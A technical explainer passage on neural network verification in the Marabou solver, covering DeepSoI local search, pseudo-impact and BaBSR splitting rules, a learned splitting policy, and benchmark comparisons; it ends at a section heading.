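For y ≤ −0.5, suppose the LP solver has returned the false solution x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0, n1 = 0.5 and n2 = 0. Both ReLUs have negative inputs, so the initial pattern adds up their outputs, and the LP solver minimises n1 + n2. The query requires n1 to exceed n2 by at least 0.5, and n2 can't be negative, so the lowest possible sum is 0.5. This already proves that no violation has both ReLUs inactive.

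Now suppose DeepSoI picks n1 at random. The new pattern is (n1 − 2·x1) + n2, which the LP solver can reduce to 0, for example at the input (0.25, 0.5). There n1 is 0.5, n2 is 0 and y is −0.5. Both ReLU constraints hold, so DeepSoI returns SAT without any case splitting. The reverse flip, from this pattern back to the previous one, would raise the cost by 0.5, and DeepSoI would accept it with probability exp(−5), or about 0.7%.

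If DeepSoI picks n2 first, the cost stays at 0.5. DeepSoI accepts the flip because the cost hasn't risen, then picks again. Flipping n1 brings the cost to 0 whichever term the cost includes for n2, so DeepSoI needs two flips on average to find a violation and never rejects a flip.

For y ≥ 0.6, all four patterns have a cost of 0.6, so DeepSoI accepts every flip until it has tried all four, then returns UNSAT. Trying every pattern is practical with two undecided ReLUs but not with hundreds. A positive cost rules out only one activation pattern, whereas an infeasible branch rules out every pattern in that branch. DeepSoI therefore rarely proves UNSAT on its own, and the verifier relies on case splits for this.

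### Convergence and cycling

Wu and colleagues prove that if a violation exists, the probability that DeepSoI finds it approaches 1 as the number of flips grows. There are finitely many phase patterns, at most n flips turn any pattern into any other, and every flip has some chance of being accepted. A long enough search will therefore almost surely visit every pattern, including one with cost 0.

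This is a weak guarantee. It doesn't limit how long the search takes, and it would also hold for a search that ignored the cost and accepted every flip. It also assumes no limit on rejections. Wu, Isac and colleagues describe DeepSoI in Marabou 2.0 as provably converging to a solution if one exists, but with T = 2 the search usually stops long before the proof could apply. The verifier's completeness comes from the case splits instead.

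DeepSoI still has an advantage over Reluplex's repairs, which can cycle because simplex may undo them. DeepSoI never leaves the relaxation. In the small network, when it tries the pattern with n1 and n2 inactive, the LP solver finds that the cost can't fall below 0.5, and DeepSoI then tries changing one of the terms. It may return to a pattern it has already tried, but the next flip is random, so it isn't stuck in a fixed loop. However, every flip requires a full LP optimisation.

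The verifier PeregriNN (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) also gives the LP solver an objective to minimise, the weighted sum of output − input over all neurons. Each difference is the error that the ReLU would have if it had to be active. The weights are set by layer to push as much of the total as possible towards the earliest undecided layer, and PeregriNN then splits on the neuron there with the largest value. Because the sum is already linear, PeregriNN solves one linear program at each node without searching over patterns.

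However, PeregriNN also penalises correct inactive neurons. A ReLU with input −1 and output 0 is correct, but it adds 1 to PeregriNN's total and nothing to the SoI. Wu and colleagues point out that a solution that minimises PeregriNN's total may therefore not be a real violation. Minimising the total still helped in tests by Khedr and colleagues on MNIST networks. An unweighted version proved considerably more properties than plain feasibility checks once the time limit passed about 1.2 seconds, and the weighted version did better still.

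### The 990-query study

Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI on 11 networks, with 90 queries for each:

- Three MNIST networks and three TaxiNet networks, all larger than the ones in the 2020 experiments.
- Three CIFAR10 networks, which classify small colour photographs.
- Two GTSR networks, which recognise German traffic signs. These queries ask whether a given amount of artificial haze can change the answer.

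Each run had one processor thread, 8 GB of memory and a one-hour time limit. All Marabou configurations started from the same neuron bounds and used Gurobi to solve linear programs.

The simplest baseline solves the plain relaxation at each node and splits by the polarity-based rule from Split-and-Conquer. The second configuration is identical except that it runs DeepSoI at each node, so any difference between them comes from the local search. This makes the comparison cleaner than those in the 2020 experiments. The third describes the network exactly in a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), with a yes-or-no variable for each undecided phase, and leaves the whole search to Gurobi.

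| Network | ReLUs | Plain LP | With DeepSoI | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 512 | 47 | 66 | 77 |
| MNIST 2 | 1,024 | 24 | 36 | 29 |
| MNIST 3 | 1,536 | 21 | 34 | 23 |
| TaxiNet 1 | 688 | 61 | 80 | 90 |
| TaxiNet 2 | 2,048 | 2 | 70 | 40 |
| TaxiNet 3 | 2,752 | 64 | 87 | 89 |
| CIFAR10 base | 1,226 | 26 | 69 | 76 |
| CIFAR10 wide | 4,804 | 18 | 41 | 38 |
| CIFAR10 deep | 5,196 | 21 | 51 | 30 |
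| GTSR 1 | 600 | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| GTSR 2 | 2,784 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Published total | | 463 | 711 | 673 |

(The rows add up to 464, 713 and 672, so the published table contains small errors, but they are too small to affect the comparison.)

DeepSoI raised the number of solved queries from 463 to 711. The gain was largest on TaxiNet 2, where the plain LP search solved 2 queries and DeepSoI solved 70. On the traffic-sign networks, the plain LP search solved all 180 queries in 6,891 seconds, while Marabou with DeepSoI solved 179 in 12,407 seconds. Only the amount of haze varies in these queries, so the possible inputs form a line rather than a region with hundreds of dimensions. That probably makes the queries easy for ordinary splitting, so local search mostly adds work.

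The MILP baseline did better than DeepSoI on the smallest network in each of the MNIST, TaxiNet and CIFAR10 groups. DeepSoI did better on five of the six larger networks and solved two fewer queries than the baseline on the sixth, TaxiNet 3.

Wu and colleagues also compared DeepSoI with the Reluplex procedure in Marabou. Reluplex solved 263 queries, and DeepSoI with pseudo-impact splitting solved 730. However, the plain LP search, which has no local search, solved 463. Reluplex solved only 2 queries on GTSR 2, where the plain LP search solved all 90. Something other than the quality of the repairs must have limited Reluplex, perhaps a slower LP solver, so the gap of 467 queries between Reluplex and DeepSoI overstates the advantage of local search over repairs.

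To test the Metropolis-Hastings rule, Wu and colleagues tried a greedy variant of DeepSoI modelled on WalkSAT, a local search method for SAT. It moves to a neighbouring pattern with a lower cost if there is one, and otherwise to a random neighbour. With both using pseudo-impact splitting, DeepSoI solved 730 queries and the greedy variant 721. On another 540 MNIST and CIFAR10 queries, where the attack aimed for the second most likely label instead of a random one, DeepSoI solved 307 and the greedy variant 293.

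The difference is small, and the greedy variant was sometimes much faster. Both solved all 180 traffic-sign queries, the greedy variant in 10,985 seconds and DeepSoI in 25,664. Searching for a low SoI seems to matter a lot, and the exact search method much less.

DeepSoI with pseudo-impact solved 136 of the 270 MNIST queries, and the verifier PeregriNN solved 121. Wu and colleagues turned off PeregriNN's initial test of random inputs to compare the main search procedures. They didn't run PeregriNN on the other networks because it couldn't read those networks' file format.

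Wu and colleagues ran ERAN, a verifier that relies on more elaborate bound calculations, on all 990 queries. Its better configuration solved 663, compared with 730 for DeepSoI. ERAN beat DeepSoI on the same three small networks where the MILP baseline did. It also solved more queries than DeepSoI when the time limit was below about 30 seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest that DeepSoI spends longer at each node, which wastes time on easy queries that a few quick splits would settle.

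With two threads each, DeepSoI solved 742 queries and ERAN solved 673. Wu and colleagues ran DeepSoI with polarity-based splitting on one thread and pseudo-impact splitting on the other. Both verifiers solved most of the UNSAT queries quickly, and each solved a few that the other missed. DeepSoI's lead came mainly from the SAT queries, of which it solved significantly more, as one would expect from a procedure that looks for violations and can rarely rule them out.

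The study left out verifiers that run on GPUs because Marabou runs on CPUs. Later results from the field's annual competition don't provide the missing comparison. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a Marabou entry that combined its "specialized convex optimization procedure" with bound tightening and Split-and-Conquer. Marabou isn't among the tools listed by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, or by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN, which runs its bound calculations on GPUs, won in both 2025 and 2026.

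### How long to search before splitting

The rejection limit T controls how long DeepSoI searches before it splits. Wu and colleagues varied T from 1 to 6 on 360 queries, half for MNIST 1 and half for TaxiNet 1. They split on the ReLUs in a fixed order, so that T couldn't affect the choice of splits, and used Marabou's simplex solver instead of Gurobi.

| Rejection limit T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
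|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT queries solved | 192 | 199 | 196 | 204 | 203 | 207 |
| UNSAT queries solved | 91 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Average seconds on UNSAT | 98 | 129 | 84 | 108 | 137 | 188 |
| Average search states on UNSAT | 12,948 | 12,712 | 6,122 | 5,586 | 6,404 | 8,948 |

The averages cover the UNSAT queries that every setting solved. (The paper counts 95 of these, which can't be right, because no setting solved more than 91.)

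A longer search helped on SAT queries, as expected. More surprisingly, it also shrank the search tree on UNSAT queries, where there is no violation to find. The average number of search states on these queries fell by more than half between T = 1 and T = 4.

Wu and colleagues think this happened because Marabou's simplex solver derives new bounds on the neurons while it minimises each phase pattern. These bounds remain valid after the search for a violation fails, leaving fewer cases to split. Marabou had already run a separate bound-tightening method on these queries, so simplex must have found bounds that this method missed.

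A smaller search tree didn't always save time. At T = 6 the verifier visited fewer states than at T = 1 but took almost twice as long, because it spent more time at each state. T = 3 was fastest on UNSAT queries, and T = 2, the value used in the main study, was slower than T = 1. The experiment used only about 90 queries and the pattern was uneven, so it doesn't establish a best value. The main study may also have missed much of the benefit of this kind of reuse because it used Gurobi, and Wu and colleagues recommend adding such reuse to solvers like Gurobi.

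### Finding smaller attacks than AutoAttack

Adversarial attacks are fast methods for finding inputs that a network gets wrong. If they could find every violation that a solver finds on SAT queries, there would be little reason to use a verifier for this. Wu and colleagues therefore compared DeepSoI with AutoAttack, a strong attack that combines four others.

The experiment used the first 40 correctly classified test images for each of the three MNIST networks, 120 cases in all. For each case, a binary search with AutoAttack looked for the smallest change to the pixels that made the network give a wrong answer. Marabou then checked whether a change 2% smaller could also cause a wrong answer. If the result was SAT, the size was reduced by another 2% and Marabou checked again, until it returned UNSAT or reached its 30-minute limit.

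Marabou found a smaller change than AutoAttack in 53.3% of the cases. The average reduction was 26.3%, which takes about 15 consecutive SAT answers, and the largest was 58%. AutoAttack had therefore considerably overestimated these networks' robustness.

AutoAttack looks for any successful change within a given size rather than the smallest one, so it is not an ideal baseline for this test. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is designed to find small changes. Marabou with DeepSoI improved on that attack more often, in 85.2% of cases, but the median reduction in the size of the change was only 6%, compared with 22% for AutoAttack. The networks were also small for image recognition, with at most 1,536 ReLUs, and attacks can handle much larger ones.

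### Later uses of the idea

The SoI can be defined for any activation function made of linear pieces. Each piece has its own error, and the smallest of these takes the place of the ReLU's error in the sum. Wu, Isac and colleagues report that Marabou 2.0 supports DeepSoI for all the piecewise-linear activation functions it handles.

DeepSoI uses randomness to choose which phase pattern to try at one node of the tree. A verifier can also use randomness to choose which node to explore next. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) ranks the open subproblems by how likely they are to contain a violation. Because this ranking may be wrong, one variant also explores unpromising subproblems, often at the start and less often as the search goes on. This variant draws on simulated annealing, which is closely related to DeepSoI's acceptance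 rule.

The most direct successor is *Soy* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a solver for robot planning. It handles systems that must be in exactly one of several modes at each moment, like a walking robot that must step on one of several stepping stones. A relaxation allows the foot to be 60% on one stone and 40% on another. The error at that step is 1 minus the largest share, here 0.4, and Soy tries to reduce the sum of these errors over the whole route to zero. Choosing one stone for each step makes the sum linear, just as choosing one term for each ReLU does in DeepSoI.

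When a sequence of modes has a positive cost, Soy records it as impossible. Before trying another sequence, Soy uses a SAT solver to check it against those already ruled out, so it never repeats a failed attempt. DeepSoI picks its flips at random and keeps no comparable record to guide them.

Wu, Wu and colleagues tested Soy on 400 planning problems with a 20-minute limit for each. It solved them all in a total of 6,367 seconds. When it picked its attempts at random in the style of WalkSAT, without checking them against the record, it still solved all 400 but took 9,155 seconds. Without any local search, it solved only 203.

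Here too, the value of local search depended heavily on the problem. On one set of 100 stepping-stone problems, Soy solved all of them without local search and took only about 20% longer than with it. On 200 problems in which a paddle has to rotate a ball, it solved 14 without local search and all 200 with it. All 400 problems in the experiment had solutions, so it tested Soy only on the equivalent of SAT queries, where DeepSoI is also strongest.

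## Choosing splits by pseudo-impact, and the default search of Marabou 2.0

When DeepSoI stops at a node without finding a solution, the verifier has to split. By then, the local search has flipped the error terms of some ReLUs and computed how much each flip changed the minimised cost. Wu and colleagues, who introduced DeepSoI in 2022, used these changes in a splitting rule called pseudo-impact, introduced at the same time. Unlike polarity, which depends only on a ReLU's input range, pseudo-impact depends on how the total violation changed when the search tried the ReLU's other phase.

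### Pseudo-costs in mixed-integer programming

Pseudo-impact is named after pseudo-cost branching, a method in mixed-integer linear programming. Wu and colleagues cite a 1971 paper by Bénichou and colleagues for the method. A mixed-integer solver faces much the same choice as a network verifier. Its relaxation may give fractional values, such as 0.4, to variables that must be 0 or 1. The solver then picks one of these variables and splits the problem into a part where it is 0 and a part where it is 1. A split is good if it makes the best achievable objective much worse in at least one part, because the solver can discard any part that can't beat a solution it already has.

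Finding the exact change would require solving both parts, so the solver predicts it from earlier splits. Suppose that raising a variable from 0.4 to 1 once worsened the objective by 3, which is 5 per unit. If the same variable later has the value 0.8, the solver predicts that raising it to 1 will worsen the objective by about 0.2 × 5 = 1. The variable's pseudo-cost is the average of these per-unit changes over its earlier splits.

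A verification query has constraints to satisfy but usually no objective to minimise, so the sum of infeasibilities serves as the quantity to track in this way.

### The update rule

Every ReLU n starts with a pseudo-impact PI(n) of 0. Whenever DeepSoI tries flipping n's error term, the verifier takes Δ, the absolute difference between the minimised costs before and after the flip, and updates

PI(n) = γ·PI(n) + (1 − γ)·Δ

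Wu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so each new value is halfway between the old value and Δ. When the verifier has to split, it chooses the ReLU with the largest pseudo-impact.

In the small network with the query y ≤ −0.5, suppose DeepSoI flips n2 first. The cost stays at 0.5, so Δ is 0 and PI(n2) stays at 0. DeepSoI then flips n1, which lowers the cost to 0, so Δ is 0.5 and PI(n1) becomes 0.5·0 + 0.5·0.5 = 0.25. DeepSoI has now found a violation, so the verifier never uses the scores. If it had to split, it would choose n1, the same neuron it would choose by polarity.

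The rule takes almost no extra computation, because DeepSoI already computes both costs to decide whether to accept the flip. Measuring the impact of every ReLU directly would require solving at least one more linear program per undecided ReLU at every node. The update also counts rejected flips, which matters because DeepSoI rejects only flips that raise the cost and is most likely to reject those that raise it most.

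Halving the old value at each update gives recent flips more weight. If a ReLU's first three flips have Δ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, its pseudo-impact ends at about 0.39, compared with about 0.24 if the order is reversed. Wu and colleagues favour recent flips because these are more likely to be relevant to the current phase pattern. As a side effect, the score depends on how often the search has tried flipping a ReLU. One flip with Δ = 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, and three such flips give about 0.44.

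The range of a ReLU's input also limits how large Δ can be. The ReLU's two error terms, output − input and output, differ by its input. If the input lies between a and b, flipping the term changes the cost function by at most the larger of −a and b at any point, so the minimised cost can't change by more than that either. Pseudo-impact therefore avoids polarity's weakness with neurons like ReLU(0.02·x1), for which Δ can't exceed 0.02.

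The same limit also makes pseudo-impact sensitive to how a ReLU's weights are scaled. Dividing a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output and the ReLU's polarity unchanged. But the limit on Δ becomes 100 times smaller, so the ReLU may get a low pseudo-impact score even though it matters as much as before.

### Why a large change should help

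A split on n creates one branch in which output − input must be 0 and one in which output must be 0. If Δ is large, one phase leaves the network much closer to satisfying all its ReLUs than the other. DeepSoI has less violation left to remove in that phase's branch, which helps if the query is SAT. The other branch is more likely to be infeasible, which helps if the query is UNSAT. If Δ is close to 0, both branches may be about as hard as the original query.

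Both effects appear in the small network, where splitting on n1 gives one infeasible branch and one that contains all the violations.

This argument is stronger for SAT queries than for UNSAT ones. To prove UNSAT, the verifier has to close both branches, and a large Δ suggests only that one of them will be easy. The branch with the lower cost may be harder to rule out because it comes closer to a solution. Pseudo-impact therefore favors splits whose branches differ, whereas polarity is meant to pick splits whose branches are similarly difficult. Pseudo-impact also uses the absolute value of the change in cost, so it doesn't show which phase lowered the cost, and the verifier can't use it alone to choose which branch to explore first.

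The scores are least reliable near the root, where the choice of split matters most. A wasted split at the root can double the whole tree, while one near a leaf affects only a small part of it. But at the root, DeepSoI has run only once and may have stopped after two rejected flips. With hundreds of undecided ReLUs in the network, most scores are still 0, which can mean either that flipping the ReLU had no effect or that DeepSoI never tried it. Wu and colleagues therefore use a static rule near the root, such as the polarity-based one, and switch to pseudo-impact at a depth of about three. If the root has depth 0, the static rule chooses at most seven splits (one at the root, two below it and four below those).

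### Pseudo-impact against polarity

Wu and colleagues compared the two rules on their 990 queries, running DeepSoI with the same settings for both. The table shows how many queries each rule solved and the total time in seconds on those queries.

| Network | Polarity: solved | Polarity: seconds | Pseudo-impact: solved | Pseudo-impact: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 66 | 5,635 | 70 | 5,976 |
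| MNIST 2 | 36 | 4,356 | 31 | 757 |
| MNIST 3 | 34 | 9,519 | 35 | 8,327 |
| TaxiNet 1 | 80 | 4,257 | 89 | 1,390 |
| TaxiNet 2 | 70 | 5,503 | 71 | 6,889 |
| TaxiNet 3 | 87 | 1,034 | 88 | 2,164 |
| CIFAR10 base | 69 | 6,286 | 73 | 16,469 |
| CIFAR10 wide | 41 | 4,619 | 42 | 8,129 |
| CIFAR10 deep | 51 | 17,679 | 51 | 15,056 |
| GTSR 1 | 89 | 4,900 | 90 | 15,238 |
| GTSR 2 | 90 | 7,507 | 90 | 10,426 |
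| Published total | 711 | 71,294 | 730 | 90,822 |

Pseudo-impact solved 19 more queries than polarity by the published totals, or 17 more by the sum of the individual rows. It gained the most on TaxiNet, where it solved 11 more queries across the three networks. Polarity led only on MNIST 2, the network with four hidden layers, where it solved 36 queries to pseudo-impact's 31. Wu and colleagues write that this five-query lead was on MNIST 1, but their table shows pseudo-impact ahead by four queries there.

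The gain is also concentrated in a few networks. Pseudo-impact solved 17 more queries than polarity on MNIST 1, TaxiNet 1 and CIFAR10 base, which are the smallest networks in their groups. The two rules solved the same total number of queries on the other eight networks. One possible reason is that a short local search can try a larger share of the ReLUs in a small network, leaving fewer scores at 0 when the verifier has to split. Nobody has tested this explanation. DeepSoI is also random, so a difference of one or two queries on a network may be chance.

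Wu and colleagues chose γ and DeepSoI's other settings because they worked best on a subset of the MNIST queries. This could have given pseudo-impact an unfair advantage on MNIST, but each rule solved 136 MNIST queries in total, and pseudo-impact's lead came from the other networks.

The times are mixed. On TaxiNet 1, pseudo-impact solved nine more queries in about a third of the time. On GTSR 2, where both rules solved every query, it took 39% longer. On GTSR 1, it solved one more query but took 10,338 seconds longer, and the extra query can account for at most 3,600 of those seconds. But when Wu and colleagues replaced DeepSoI with its greedy variant, pseudo-impact took only 4,805 seconds on GTSR 1, so the splitting rule alone doesn't explain the slowdown.

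Running both rules in parallel solved 742 queries. Picking the better rule for each network would have solved 735, so the two runs must sometimes have solved different queries on the same network. This could be because the rules suit different queries, or because two random searches have two chances to succeed. Separating these explanations would require running pseudo-impact twice with different random seeds, and Wu and colleagues don't report such a test. The parallel run solved 12 more queries than pseudo-impact alone, but it also used twice as many processor threads.

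On this evidence, the choice between polarity and pseudo-impact matters much less than whether the verifier runs a local search at all. Adding DeepSoI to the plain LP search, with polarity in both cases, gained 248 queries. (Swisa and Katz later tested pseudo-impact against other splitting rules.)

### The default search in Marabou 2.0

Marabou 2.0 made this combination its default. Wu, Isac and colleagues write that the solver tightens the neurons' bounds at each new search state and then runs DeepSoI, which replaced the Reluplex procedure. If DeepSoI finds no answer, the solver splits on the ReLU with the largest pseudo-impact. Users can choose another splitting rule. In 2026, Isac listed BaBSR and a rule based on ReLU violations among the options.

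The new version also carries out a split differently. The simplex method works on a table of linear equations, and adding an equation means recomputing this table from scratch. Marabou 2.0 therefore adds the equations it will need before the search starts. For a ReLU, it can define a new variable

s = output − input

and require s ≥ 0, which is true of every ReLU. To make the ReLU active, the solver then only has to lower the upper bound of s to 0. To make it inactive, it lowers the upper bound of the output to 0. These two quantities are also the ReLU's error terms in the SoI, so a split forces to zero one of the terms that DeepSoI was trying to minimise.

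To undo a split, the solver restores the old bounds, so it no longer has to save a copy of the whole table at every split. Wu, Isac and colleagues report that avoiding new equations cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half and greatly reduced memory use. (They also added data structures for conflict-driven clause learning, but in 2024 its integration was still ongoing work.)

Marabou 2.0 can run on several processors in portfolio mode, which gives every worker the whole query and a different random seed, whereas Split-and-Conquer gives each worker a different part of the query. On a SAT query, the portfolio finishes as soon as one worker finds a satisfying assignment. On an UNSAT query, each worker has to rule out every branch by itself, so extra workers help only if one of them happens to build a smaller tree. This can happen because the seed determines which flips DeepSoI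 tries, and those flips affect the pseudo-impact scores and therefore the splits. The 2022 parallel run combined two splitting rules, while this mode varies only the seed. In 2024, an interface for defining richer portfolios was still in progress.

### Marabou 2.0 against an early version

Wu, Isac and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications:

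- finding infinite loops in a robot's navigation
- checking whether haze changes a traffic-sign classifier's answer
- checking properties of activation patterns in ACAS Xu networks
- computing explanations for an MNIST classifier's answers

Each version of Marabou had one core, 8 GB of memory and an hour per query, and Marabou 2.0 used its own simplex engine instead of Gurobi. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as the earlier version on 428 queries (57%) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35%). Median peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

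Some of the largest gains were on the robot-navigation queries. On five UNSAT queries for one controller, the early version timed out after an hour, while Marabou 2.0 finished each in 6 to 14 minutes. One SAT query went from 1,763 seconds to 0.5 seconds. But some SAT queries became slower, including one that went from 0.4 seconds to 36 and another from 0.2 to 26.

The comparison can't show how much of the speedup came from DeepSoI and pseudo-impact, because several other parts of the solver changed too. If the early version spent nearly all its time in simplex, halving the simplex time would by itself make it almost twice as fast. One preprocessing pass became about 60 times faster. Marabou 2.0 also tightens bounds by default with the DeepPoly analysis, whereas the early version used an older method, symbolic bound propagation. Better bounds can shrink the search tree under any splitting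 rule. Wu, Isac and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so the 2022 comparisons are better evidence about the search strategy.

Marabou last entered the field's annual competition in 2024. It came third of eight tools in the original regular-track ranking (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

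## Choosing splits with a policy learned from earlier queries

Polarity and pseudo-impact are fixed rules, which the user chooses before the search starts. Swisa and Katz argue that nobody knows beforehand which rule will suit a query, and that the best rule may change during the search as the bounds tighten. Users often run many related queries on one network, and a fixed rule makes no use of the earlier ones. Swisa and Katz therefore used reinforcement learning to train a policy to choose Marabou's splits, and compared it with polarity, pseudo-impact and a third fixed rule, BaBSR.

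### How BaBSR scores a ReLU

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* introduced BaBSR, which estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound on the network's output. Strong branching is more thorough and computes the bounds of both halves for every candidate. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes BaBSR as a fast approximation of strong branching, which is impractical with so many ReLUs to try.

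Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on the output. One backward pass through the network gives each ReLU a weight ν, which is positive if raising the ReLU's output lowers the bound. For a ReLU with bias b and an input between l and u, the score is

|min(s·ν·b, (s − 1)·ν·b) + h·max(ν, 0)|

where s = u/(u − l) and h = −u·l/(u − l). Here s is the slope of the upper side of the triangle relaxation, and h is the triangle's height at input 0, which is the largest error the relaxation allows. The first term estimates how fixing the phase changes the bias's contribution to the bound. The second is the error that a split would remove, multiplied by its weight. (Swisa and Katz print a slightly different formula, with a maximum instead of the minimum and without the factor l in the last term.)

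A split also changes terms from earlier layers, but BaBSR ignores these, so it can score every ReLU in the same backward pass. The shortcut works best when the weights within each layer have similar magnitudes. If all the scores are close to zero, they are unreliable for choosing a split, and the verifier needs a backup rule.

Both biases in the small network are zero, so only the second term of the BaBSR score matters. For the query y ≤ −0.5, the verifier needs a lower bound on y. Raising n1 lowers y, so n1 has weight 1 and scores 1. Raising n2 raises y, so n2 scores 0. BaBSR therefore picks n1, as polarity does.

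For y ≥ 0.6, the verifier needs an upper bound on y and the signs reverse. Now n1 scores 0 and n2 scores 2/3, so BaBSR picks n2. Polarity would still pick n1, because it doesn't depend on the property. Either split proves UNSAT here, but splitting on n1 leaves y as high as 0.5 in one branch, while splitting on n2 limits y to 0 in both.

### No fixed rule wins everywhere

Davis and colleagues ran BaBSR and pseudo-impact in Marabou on three sets of queries, with four cores and 30 minutes for each query. The NAP queries describe input regions by the activation patterns that the inputs produce, and the NN4Sys networks perform computer-system tasks such as database indexing. MNIST network sizes are given as layers × neurons per layer.

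| Benchmark | Queries | Solved with BaBSR | Solved with pseudo-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 19 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 82 |
| MNIST 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 130 |
| MNIST 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 405 |
| MNIST 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 298 |
| MNIST 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 240 |

Each rule does better on three of the six rows, and the totals are close, at 1,192 and 1,174 queries solved. But the worse rule solved 53 fewer queries on the 20-layer MNIST network and 35 fewer on the two-layer one. This supports the first objection to fixed rules, though it doesn't test the second, that the best rule changes within a single search.

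### Splitting as a learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. It learns which actions lead to the most reward in the long run.

The state describes the current node of the search tree. For each ReLU, it includes the input bounds, the phase if known, the ReLU's error in the sum of infeasibilities, and its polarity and BaBSR scores. It also includes the number of undecided ReLUs, the depth in the tree and the number of splits so far. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, the state has roughly 1,800 numbers. Because it includes the scores used by two of the fixed rules, the agent could learn to follow polarity in some states and BaBSR in others.

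An action consists of an undecided ReLU and the phase to try first. The small network has four possible actions at the root, and an ACAS Xu network has up to 600.

The reward penalizes large subtrees. If k ReLUs are undecided when the agent chooses, the penalty is the number of splits the verifier makes in the resulting subtree divided by 2^k − 1, the number of splits in a full tree over k ReLUs. In the small network, k is 2 at the root, so a full tree has three splits. For the query y ≤ −0.5, choosing "n2, active first" finds a violation after one split, for a penalty of 1/3. Choosing "n2, inactive first" can reach the false solution and need a second split, for a penalty of 2/3. A rule that picked only the ReLU would treat these two actions as the same.

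The penalty is much less informative when many ReLUs are undecided. With k = 10, a subtree of 100 splits receives a penalty of about 0.1. With k = 100, a subtree of a million splits receives a penalty of less than 10^−23, practically the same as a subtree of one split. The penalty is therefore little help in judging splits near the root, where a bad choice does the most damage.

### Learning from demonstrations

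The agent uses a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. After each action, training moves this estimate towards

r + γ·Q′(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action with the highest Q in s′, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Q′ is a second copy of the network. Double DQN uses one copy to choose a′ and the other to evaluate it, which keeps the agent from systematically overestimating future rewards. The agent sometimes picks an action at random to discover new ones.

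Learning by trial and error alone failed, which is unsurprising given the size of the problem. An untrained agent has hundreds of actions to choose from at each split, and a few bad choices can produce a tree too large to finish. With so many ReLUs undecided, the agent can then learn little from the penalty about which choices were bad.

Swisa and Katz therefore began with demonstrations. They recorded the splits that the fixed heuristics made on some queries and trained the agent to give each demonstrated action a clearly higher value than the alternatives. The agent then started making its own choices and learning from the results. With this method, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), the agent starts with a competent policy and can depart from it when it learns that other splits work better. Training took about two hours per agent and used about 5% of the queries.

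### The ACAS Xu experiment

Swisa and Katz tested the policies on 180 safety queries and 3,000 robustness queries, all on ACAS Xu networks. In a robustness query, the verifier checks whether a small change to a given input can change the network's advice. In the averages, each timeout counts as the full time limit, which was one hour for the safety queries.

| Queries | Policy | SAT | UNSAT | Timeouts | Average seconds | Average iterations |
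|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Learned | 42 | 105 | 23 | 693 | 838,987 |
| Safety | Polarity | 40 | 103 | 27 | 771 | 795,487 |
| Safety | Pseudo-impact | 23 | 84 | 63 | 1,347 | 1,183,587 |
| Safety | BaBSR | 41 | 104 | 25 | 776 | 779,218 |
| Robustness | Learned | 253 | 2,595 | 122 | 328 | 235,691 |
| Robustness | Polarity | 252 | 2,574 | 144 | 349 | 222,904 |
| Robustness | Pseudo-impact | 88 | 2,319 | 563 | 750 | 732,681 |
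| Robustness | BaBSR | 244 | 2,550 | 176 | 377 | 265,503 |

(Each safety row adds up to 170 queries and each robustness row to 2,970, slightly fewer than the full sets.)

The learned policy solved the most queries and had the lowest average time on both the safety and robustness sets. On the robustness queries, it reduced time by 5.88% compared with polarity and 56.20% compared with pseudo-impact, the smallest and largest reductions Swisa and Katz report. On the safety queries, it was about 10% faster than polarity, 11% faster than BaBSR and 49% faster than pseudo-impact.

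The learned policy's lead over polarity comes entirely from fewer timeouts. On the safety queries it had four fewer, and at an hour each, these lower its average by 85 seconds, more than the actual difference of 79. Both policies averaged just under four minutes on the queries they solved. This fits Swisa and Katz's plot of solved queries against time, in which the learned policy closely tracked the best fixed rule on easy queries and did better on hard ones. But the safety result rests on a net gain of four queries out of 170. The robustness result, with 22 fewer timeouts, is somewhat firmer.

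The agent took less time than polarity, although it needed about 5% more iterations on the safety queries and 6% more on the robustness queries. Its iterations must therefore have been shorter on average, and the counts don't support smaller search trees as the explanation for its speed. Its splits may have led to subproblems that were easier to solve, but the tables don't show whether this happened.

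All four policies used pseudo-impact for the first three splits, so the experiment compares them only on later splits. Wu and colleagues had recommended the reverse in 2022, with a static rule near the root. A different rule for the first three splits might have improved all four policies and changed the gaps between them.

The largest difference in the table is between pseudo-impact and everything else. Pseudo-impact, which is Marabou 2.0's default rule, solved 107 safety queries, while polarity solved 143 and BaBSR 145. Even on SAT queries, where one would expect it to be strongest, it found only 88 violations in the robustness set, compared with polarity's 252. The safety queries it solved took only about 20 seconds on average, so it seems to have solved queries either early or not at all. Pseudo-impact slightly outperformed polarity in the 2022 study, but on image networks rather than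 ACAS Xu. Someone verifying ACAS Xu networks with Marabou would get most of the learned policy's benefit, without any training, by changing the default to polarity.

### When training pays for itself

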